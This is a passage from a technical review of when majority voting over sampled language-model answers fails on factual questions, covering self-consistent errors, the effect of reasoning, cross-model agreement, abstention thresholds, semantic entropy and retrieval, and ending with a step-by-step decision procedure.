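For all three models, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59 to 78% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The rest may not indicate dependence between samples, because the answers came from 53 people on a university course who each wrote their own prompts, and the models' preferences probably changed from run to run. Allowing for these changes more than accounted for the remaining agreement on AIME. When Zhang and colleagues sampled five open models themselves with one fixed prompt, independent draws reproduced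 nearly all of the agreement on both tests.

These results show that independent sampling does not prevent a wrong answer if the model already tends toward one. They do not identify where that tendency comes from.

### Errors that every sample repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about factual recall. The researchers sampled 15 answers to each question from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ, in addition to the greedy answer. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. A separate language model judged whether two answers were equivalent.

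In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion weights, larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model's remaining errors are therefore more likely to be ones that voting cannot correct. GPT-5's repeated errors on the law school admission questions fit this pattern.

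The count depends on the temperature, which was 0.5. Suppose the model assigns a one-word wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the right answer 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is 3.5%. At 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and the chance that all 15 samples give it rises to about 40%. A vote would fail on this question at either temperature, because the wrong answer only has to be the most common one, not unanimous. Self-consistent errors are therefore only some of the wrong answers that win a vote.

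Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing methods can tell these errors from correct answers. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the range over four models and both question sets.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
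|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in meaning among ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The method in the first row measures something close to a vote share. It fails partly because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of disagreement. Some correct answers vary between samples, so the method often rates them as more suspicious than the errors, which is why its scores fall below 0.5. The other rows are more informative because their methods don't rely on agreement. Those methods also do worse on self-consistent errors, though the classifier's scores suggest that the model's internal activity still contains some sign of the error.

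A model can give a confident wrong answer even when it knows the fact. *HACK* (2025) examined false answers about facts that the models knew, and found that 9% to 43% of these answers had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

The reliability of a unanimous vote varies widely with the difficulty of the questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each question in several medical question sets.

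| Question set | Questions with unanimous answers | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, all eight answers agreed on more than a quarter of the questions, and nearly four in five of those unanimous answers were wrong. A different model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, was wrong on only 6.2% of its unanimous answers to MedQA. The accuracy of a threshold such as "trust eight out of eight" therefore varies, and anyone who relies on one has to test it on the model and the kind of question at hand.

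### What changes when the model reasons first

Althoubi tested how reasoning affects the spread of errors. The main comparison ran two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion weights, with reasoning switched on and off. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode. Each model's weights are the same in both modes, so differences in training or size cannot explain a change in its answers.

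To measure how much errors gather, Althoubi computed the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question are the same:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and nₐ is the number of times wrong answer a occurs. The Lopez example has five wrong answers, two of them "Los Angeles" and the others all different, so C is 2/20, or 0.1.

The table shows the average C for the 8-billion-weight model and the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right. Althoubi calls these questions the "danger zone". The first three tests contain mathematics problems with open answers, and MMLU-Pro contains academic questions with ten options.

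| Test | C, reasoning off | C, reasoning on | Danger zone, off | Danger zone, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

Across both models, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on in all ten comparisons. The effect remained in all nine comparisons that had enough questions when Althoubi used only questions with at least two wrong answers in both modes. This restriction addresses the objection that a reasoning model fails on fewer and harder questions, and that wrong answers to hard questions might match more often in any mode.

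Reasoning also shrank the danger zone from 36.9% to 13.6% of the questions, averaged over both models. This counteracts the effect of more concentrated errors, and overall the vote captured about the same fraction of the possible improvement on MATH-500 for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Inside the danger zone, when at least one sample was right, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

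Weighting the votes by confidence did not solve the problem. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after correcting for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. With reasoning on, the smaller Qwen3 model tended to assign a higher probability to its final answer when that answer was wrong, the opposite of its behavior with reasoning off. This is probably because the reasoning has already committed the model to an answer before the model writes it down.

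None of these tests is a good substitute for open factual questions. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem by reasoning, which helps explain why the danger zone shrank so much in mathematics, but it has to recall a person's birthplace. The danger zone shrank much less on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which depend more on knowledge, and it may shrink even less on obscure facts. Even with reasoning, GPT-5-mini answered fewer than a quarter of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so voting would still be risky on most of them.

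Errors also coincide more often on multiple-choice questions than they would in free recall, because there are few wrong options. Some of the agreement may even come from an option's position rather than its content. Althoubi cites an experiment by Kaihua Ding, who collected the GPT-4.1 answers that Zhang and colleagues analysed. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. Position cannot explain the effect of switching reasoning on, since the options were the same in both modes, but it makes the absolute values of C hard to apply to questions without options.

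### Fifteen models voting on Colombian law

If the error comes from the model's own weights, votes from other models might correct it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models the same 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Each model answered each question once, without access to documents. The vote is across models rather than contexts, but it tests whether different weights lead to different errors.

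The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help because the models make the same mistakes.

That conclusion is too strong. The vote was nearly 10 points more accurate than the 15 models' average of about 74.6%, and it beat all but the four strongest. It gave the weakest model, with 57.7% accuracy, as much influence as the strongest, which explains part of the vote's loss to Gemini. The figure of 87% may also be inflated, because a question that only one model missed has no second wrong answer that could differ from the first. A fair summary is that voting helps when we don't know which model is best, but is less accurate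 than using the best model when we do. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* reached a similar result in mathematics. Answers from another model could improve a weaker model's vote, but the study did not show that this beats using the more accurate model alone.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. The 87% is not directly comparable, because it covers only models that were already wrong and had three wrong options to choose from. The 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly or inconsistently, and it comes from open questions with many possible wrong answers. It is probably the better guide for open factual questions, though it describes only one pair of models.

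### Rare people, places and works

Voting can fail on obscure subjects because the right answer may be too improbable to win the vote, or even to appear among the samples. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured where the right answer ranked among the model's possible next words when the model made a confident error. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the median rank was 16 for a Qwen model with 8 billion weights and 42 for Mistral-7B. A sampler that keeps the 40 most likely words would never draw an answer at rank 42. In 19.0% of Qwen's errors and 34.7% of Mistral's, the right answer was not among the first 100 words. On TriviaQA, which covers better-known facts, this happened in fewer than 8.3% of errors.

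It is less clear whether the wrong answers tend to agree across samples. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divided the answers of LLaMA-3-8B into correct answers, errors based on a learned association with the subject, and errors with no such basis. For the least popular subjects, 94% of the answers were baseless errors and 1% were association errors. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%. Baseless errors might well differ from one sample to the next. If so, the winning answer on an obscure subject would often be wrong but would have a low vote share, while errors on famous subjects would be harder to notice.

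However, a model can repeat the same wrong answer across samples because that answer is more famous than the right one. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), about 40 to 70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V2-Lite choosing Marguerite of Valois when the correct answer was the less famous Marie de' Medici. If the model leans towards the most famous candidate in every sample, voting won't correct the error. These studies compared single answers, so they don't show how often a model repeats such an error across a set of samples.

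A subject's popularity also affects accuracy less for some models than for others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) had models state facts about subjects at three levels of popularity. Between 51% and 54% of Llama 4 Scout's statements were correct at each level.

### Popular misconceptions

A vote is more likely to settle on a wrong answer when the question involves a common myth than when it involves an obscure fact, because the training text repeats the myth. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 older models on several sets of multiple-choice questions with small changes to the prompt, such as reordering the examples or the answer options. Most errors on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, stayed the same across prompts. A much larger share of errors changed with the prompt on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions.

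A model can repeat the same wrong answer even when the prompt changes. On TruthfulQA, Llama3-8B-Instruct answered about 39% of the questions correctly, and its answer changed under at least one version of the prompt on only 17%. Its answer stayed the same on the other 83%. At most 39% of the questions could have had an answer that was always right, so the model gave the same wrong answer every time on at least 44%.

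Persistent errors also occurred on medical questions. The same model repeatedly recommended tetracycline for a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, although tetracycline has known risks in pregnancy and amoxicillin does not. A doctor who asked again with the options reordered would have received the same dangerous answer and might have trusted it more.

Ganesh and colleagues also found that common methods for detecting errors separated stable answers from unstable ones much more reliably than right answers from wrong ones. Their experiment suggests that sampling again from nearly the same prompt will not stop a model from repeating a myth. They made only mild changes to the prompt, so very different contexts might still work.

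### Outdated facts

A model can't know about a change that happened after its training data ends, and if a fact changed shortly before then, the data may contain mostly the old version. In both cases, the model is more likely to give the old answer. Every sampled passage about Atlantic City's casinos could give their number as eleven because that was correct for years, and a high vote share would then reflect how long it was correct.

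The Colombian test contains one clear case, a question about job protection that depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling. Only 1 of the 15 models answered it correctly. Manrique and colleagues attribute the failures to the date of the ruling, which they place after the models' training. A single question cannot show how common the problem is. *FutureBench* provides broader evidence of the underlying weakness, since all five models adopted planted answers more often for events after their training. But those answers came from supplied passages, so the result doesn't show how often a model's own passages would agree on an outdated fact.

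### False premises

Some questions rest on a false premise. For example, "In what year did Albert Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" has no correct year because he won only one. Instructing a model to write a background document that answers the question encourages it to accept the premise. Every passage is generated from the same instruction, so they can all assume a second prize even if they give different years.

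The closest evidence in the Colombian test comes from questions where no specific option was the whole answer. The correct option was "none" for a question about the composition of Congress and "both" for one about consumer protection. All 15 models got both questions wrong. Manrique and colleagues note that the models tended to choose a plausible specific option instead. The result is only suggestive, because choosing "none" from a list is easier than rejecting an open question without being told that rejecting it is allowed.

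Leaving blank answers out of the count is especially harmful when a question has a false premise. If the question asks what year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, and five of eight passages correctly explain that he won only one, the reader gives no year for those five and the other three decide the result. Counting "the premise is false" as an answer would give it five of the eight votes.

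## What to do when agreement is not enough

Mission Hills won the vote on George Lopez's birthplace with only three of eight answers, which is weak support, and the previous examples show that even all eight answers can agree and be wrong. Declining to answer takes the least work, because it needs only the answers the model has already given. Checking the passages, searching for documents and asking another model all take more.

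### Declining when the vote share is low

The simplest rule is to return the winning answer only if it has enough votes. To decide how many are enough, we run the whole procedure on held-out questions, which have known answers and don't appear in the prompt's examples. We record how often the winning answer is right at each vote count.

The table shows an invented result for 400 such questions with eight contexts each. The last two columns give the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, with each wrong answer counted once or three times.

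| Votes needed | Questions answered | Right | Accuracy | Score, errors count once | Score, errors count three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 400 | 248 | 62% | 96 | −208 |
| 4 | 310 | 228 | 74% | 146 | −18 |
| 5 | 260 | 206 | 79% | 152 | 44 |
| 6 | 210 | 176 | 84% | 142 | 74 |
| 7 | 170 | 148 | 87% | 126 | 82 |
| 8 | 120 | 108 | 90% | 96 | 72 |

The best threshold is five votes if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and seven if it does three times as much harm. In general, if a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, and declining does neither good nor harm, answering is better than declining only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c).

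That condition applies separately to each vote count, not to the average above the threshold. When c is 3, answers need to be right 75% of the time. In the table, winners with at least six votes are right 84% of the time, but those with exactly six are right on only 28 of 40 questions, or 70%, so answering those lowers the score. If c is above 9, even unanimous answers aren't worth returning, so no threshold helps.

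A few hundred questions give only a rough estimate of accuracy. For example, 108 right answers out of 120 are consistent with a true accuracy between about 83% and 94%. Picking the best of several thresholds also tends to favor one that scored well partly by chance, so confirming the choice on fresh questions is a useful check. The held-out questions must also resemble the real ones, since unanimous answers are much less reliable on hard questions than on easy ones.

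### Semantic entropy

Vote share doesn't depend on how the losing votes are spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a measure that uses all the answers. They designed it to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked to name the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

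Their method samples ten answers and groups them by meaning. A language model judges whether one answer implies another in the context of the question, and two answers belong together only if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is then

−Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

In the simpler version, P(group) is the fraction of answers in the group. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and about 2.3 if they all differ. The Lopez votes (3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 out of 8) give an entropy of 1.49, where the maximum for eight answers is 2.08.

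Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of model and question set, using older Llama, Falcon and Mistral models that answered without background text. On average, it had a 0.79 chance of rating a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. The figure was 0.69 for entropy computed from the exact wording and 0.70 for having the model judge whether its own answer was true. Counting answers worked about as well as using the model's word probabilities, so the method also suits services that don't provide them.

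The winner's lead can be a better guide than entropy when deciding whether to return the winner of a vote. Suppose eight answers split 5–3 on one question and 5–1–1–1 on another. The entropy is 0.66 for the first and 1.07 for the second, so the first looks more certain, even though its winner leads by only two votes instead of four. Farquhar and colleagues used entropy to judge a separate answer, sampled at low temperature, rather than the winner of a vote. Entropy and the lead can be calculated from the same samples, so comparing them on the held-out questions takes almost no extra computation.

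Grouping takes some computation because the program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions. Ten answers require 18 judgements if they all agree and 90 if they all differ.

The grouping can also be too strict. The accepted launch date of BSkyB's digital television service is 1 October 1998. Some sampled answers gave the full date and one gave only the year, so the program put them in different groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer. A more serious failure occurs when the model repeats the same wrong answer every time. The entropy is then zero, and Farquhar and colleagues do not claim to detect such errors.

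### What current models do when they do not know

A threshold matters less if the model declines to answer when it lacks a fact. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis, tests whether models do this, using factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. It defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully right, including refusals and partly right answers.

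The rates differ widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

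A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers, because the rate leaves out the questions that the model gets right. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which lets readers work out the full split. The figures below are approximate because they come from rounded numbers.

| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
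| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 4–5% | 37–38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but it gives fewer wrong answers overall than Opus 5.5 because it answers more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon is rarely wrong and leaves about half of the questions without a full answer.

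When a model like Argon lacks a fact, some of its eight answers will often be refusals, and counting these in the total correctly lowers the vote share. If a model guesses instead, the only warning is disagreement between its guesses. The test scores single answers, so it doesn't measure how often those guesses agree.

Reasoning effort may also matter. Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, compared with 11% at high effort. So a threshold set at one effort level may not be right for another.

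A year earlier, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported rates of 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. Both models answered 39% of the questions correctly. The new rates are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy and added others. Jackson and colleagues also note that models that get few answers right but say when they can't answer, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, can be used to pass those questions to an outside tool.

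### Checking the facts in each passage

If declining too often is unacceptable, we can try to improve the votes by dropping passages that contain false statements. Gekhman and colleagues simulated such a filter to estimate its benefit, using 100 reasoning traces per question that they had audited for false facts. For each question, they computed the chance that a randomly chosen trace led to the right answer, first among all the traces and then among those that passed a test.

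| Traces kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state at least one fact | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The full gain is 3.4 points on SimpleQA-Verified, but 2.3 of those come from dropping traces that state no facts, which doesn't require a search. Checking whether the facts are true adds only 1.1 points there and 1.4 on EntityQuestions. Gekhman and colleagues also left out questions for which one of the groups was empty, 25 from one set of 1,000 and 39 from the other. In practice, a filter would have no traces left for a question where every trace has a false fact.

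Checking each fact takes a separate call with web search, so checking eight passages with six facts each takes 48 calls. A single search for Lopez's birthplace would probably answer the question. When a search engine is available and the question can serve as the query, looking up the answer is simpler and more reliable than checking every fact in the passages.

Checking is still useful if a person will read the passage, because the vote covers only the answer. Checking can also help when the question alone makes a poor query. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes "MCP" to mean "Multi Client Persistence" when the user clearly means "Model Context Protocol", and so searches for the wrong thing. A generated passage may supply the right search term.

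Developers could also check facts during training. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for reasoning whose facts are supported, which would shift the searches to training from the time when a user asks a question.

A strict filter can throw away correct votes. At least one of the passages that gave Mission Hills is wrong about Lopez's parents, so it would fail the check even though it leads to the right answer. Deleting only the false sentence would avoid this, but the simulation filtered only whole traces.

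A system can also check statements without a search. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies by GPT-4 into separate claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they computed the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

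The claim about Lopez's father would probably fail, since the sampled passages give three different names for him. But questioning the same model repeatedly can only reveal invented details that change from one answer to the next.

### Combining generated and retrieved text

Irrelevant search results can lead a model away from a correct answer it would otherwise give, so several systems use both generated and retrieved text. *Merging Generated and Retrieved Knowledge for Open-Domain QA* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such system, COMBO, which is based on the idea that an answer is more likely to be right if both sources support it.

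COMBO pairs each generated passage with a compatible retrieved passage, using classifiers trained on automatically generated labels to judge compatibility. A Fusion-in-Decoder reader then uses all the pairs to produce one answer. COMBO did better than the systems it was compared with on three of four question sets, and it helped more where the two sources conflicted more. Its main drawback is that both the classifiers and the reader need training.

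*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) does something similar with prompts alone. The model first writes what it knows about the question. It then receives this text and the retrieved passages, each labelled with its source, and groups the information that agrees and separates what conflicts. Finally, it chooses the answer with the most reliable support. In tests with Gemini and Claude models where the retrieved passages were useless, this was the only retrieval method compared that did about as well as the model without documents.

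The weak point of *Astute RAG* is that the same model writes some of the passages and judges all of them, and older models favored generated passages over retrieved ones. Newer models may be less biased, but anyone who combines both kinds of passage in one prompt should test for this bias. The later medical system by Li, Zhang and colleagues also combines them.

It is safer to hold separate votes over answers from generated passages and answers from retrieved ones, then check whether the winners match. Suppose each vote is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give the same answer one time in ten. The winners then match on about half of the questions, and 98% of those matching answers are right. If the votes instead give the same answer half the time when both are wrong, 92% of matching answers are right.

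Full independence is unrealistic because a model learned many of its facts from the same web pages that a search returns. A myth that is common on the web can therefore win both votes.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest searching only when the model seems uncertain. In the invented table, we could search for every question whose winning answer has fewer than seven votes and answer the other 170 from memory. That would leave 22 wrong answers among the 170, so memory would be right on 87% of them. Skipping the search makes sense only if search would be right less often than that on the same questions, or if running fewer searches is worth some lost accuracy.

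### Asking a different model

Sometimes there are no documents to search, or the search is too slow. A second model can help then, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derives how often a panel of models will agree on a wrong answer. For two models with the same accuracy a, the simplest version of the formula becomes

P(same wrong answer) = s² × [(1 − a)² + ρ × a × (1 − a)]

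Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail on the same questions. The other quantity, s, is the chance that a model's wrong answer is the popular wrong answer.

Two models that are each right 70% of the time, with ρ = 0.3, are both right on 55.3% of the questions. If s is 0.5, they share a wrong answer on 3.8%, so when they agree, their answer is right about 94% of the time. If s is 0.9, they share a wrong answer on 12.4%, and the answer they agree on is right only 82% of the time. Questions about a common misconception are probably closer to the second case, so a second model's agreement adds much less on those questions than it seems to.

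In the main experiment, Liu took 12 answers per question from the model Qwen3-235B and had a panel of four models from different companies choose among them. The panel's choice was more accurate than a vote over the 12 answers by 7.2 points on olympiad mathematics, 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and 2.6 points on GPQA, although the GPQA difference could be due to chance. The vote scored only 33.3% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%. That is surprisingly low for such a large model, so the setup may have left the panel unusually many errors to correct.

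All four models sometimes agreed on the same wrong answer, which is the more worrying result for factual questions. This happened on 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions, but never on the AIME competition problems. Liu attributes the 14.3% to MMLU-Pro's ten answer options, arguing that they force wrong answers to coincide. This is doubtful because GPQA has only four options, which should make wrong answers coincide more often, yet its rate was lower. Shared false beliefs or mistakes in the answer key seem more likely. The models in the Colombian law study also tended to choose the same wrong option.

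Liu also found that agreement within one model can be a better guide to whether its answer is right than agreement across a panel of models, even though the panel's answers are more accurate. A threshold that works for one kind of agreement therefore shouldn't be reused for the other.

Another approach keeps the first model's vote unless a second model strongly disagrees. In November 2026, Terry Ma and Aidan Zhang's *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* tested this with three open models on 150 competition mathematics questions. They started from a vote over 16 responses and replaced the winner only if enough of eight new responses agreed on a different answer. They tried minimums of five, six, seven and eight.

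When the second model was more accurate than the first, it corrected more votes than it made wrong at every threshold. Its corrections fell from 9.0 per 100 questions when five responses had to match to 0.5 when all eight did. When the second model was less accurate, it made more votes wrong than it corrected at the two lower thresholds. New responses from the first model hardly ever changed the result.

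The gains from adding a better second model are less useful than they look. Adding either of the two stronger models to the weakest one gave lower accuracy than a simple vote over the stronger model's eight responses alone, which also avoids generating the first 16 responses. Combining the two stronger models showed no clear gain over using the better of them alone. Ma and Zhang conclude that one should use the more accurate model on its own before adding it to a weaker one.

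These results may not carry over to factual recall, because wrong answers to open mathematics problems tend to scatter, whereas wrong answers about facts can repeat a common myth. Another of their methods had the first model write programs and used the programs' output as the new answers. With six of eight matching, this corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 questions and made no correct votes wrong. For a factual question, the closest equivalent is probably a search, since it also brings in information from outside the model's own text.

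A second model can also help without answering the question. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activity as it read the answer. They then combined this classifier's score with that of a similar classifier for the first model. Combining the scores raised the chance of ranking a self-consistent error as more suspicious than a correct answer from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93, depending on the models and the question set.

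For one 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the best results came from large second models. With a 72-billion-weight Qwen model, the best setting ignored the first model's activity. The method needs a set of questions with known answers and access to both models' internals, so people who use a closed commercial model can't apply it.

### A decision procedure

The steps below are ordered for cases where a search takes more resources than sampling eight contexts. If searching takes few resources and the documents are good, starting with step 4 is better.

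1. If the fact may have changed since the model's training data ended, go straight to step 4. The vote share says nothing about whether an answer is out of date.
2. Estimate c, how much more harm a wrong answer does than a right one does good, and compute c/(1 + c). If even unanimous answers to similar held-out questions are less accurate than that, don't rely on the vote. Get the answer from a trusted document or an expert, or decline.
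3. Otherwise, sample eight contexts and vote. Return the winner if held-out questions with the same vote count were accurate enough. Use separate held-out questions for obscure subjects, where the same count may mean something different. If the question touches on a popular myth or seems to have a false premise, go on to step 4 even if the vote was unanimous.
4. Search, answer from each retrieved passage separately, and vote again. If the fact is stable and both votes agree, return the answer. If they disagree or the fact is recent, rely on the documents only if they are current and several independent ones agree. Otherwise, decline.
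5. If there is nothing to search, use the model that does best on similar held-out questions, with a threshold set for that model. Decline if its vote falls short, or if the fact is too recent for it to know.

Based on the figures in the invented table, the Lopez question would go from step 3 to step 4 even if a mistake did little harm, because winning answers with fewer than four votes were right on only 20 of 90 questions. The question about the number of casinos in Atlantic City would go to step 4 at once, even though all eight passages might give the number as eleven. The question about treating a pregnant woman for suspected Lyme disease would stop at step 2. If a wrong answer does a hundred times as much harm as a right one does good, the required accuracy is 99%, but the unanimous answers in the table were right only 90% of the time.
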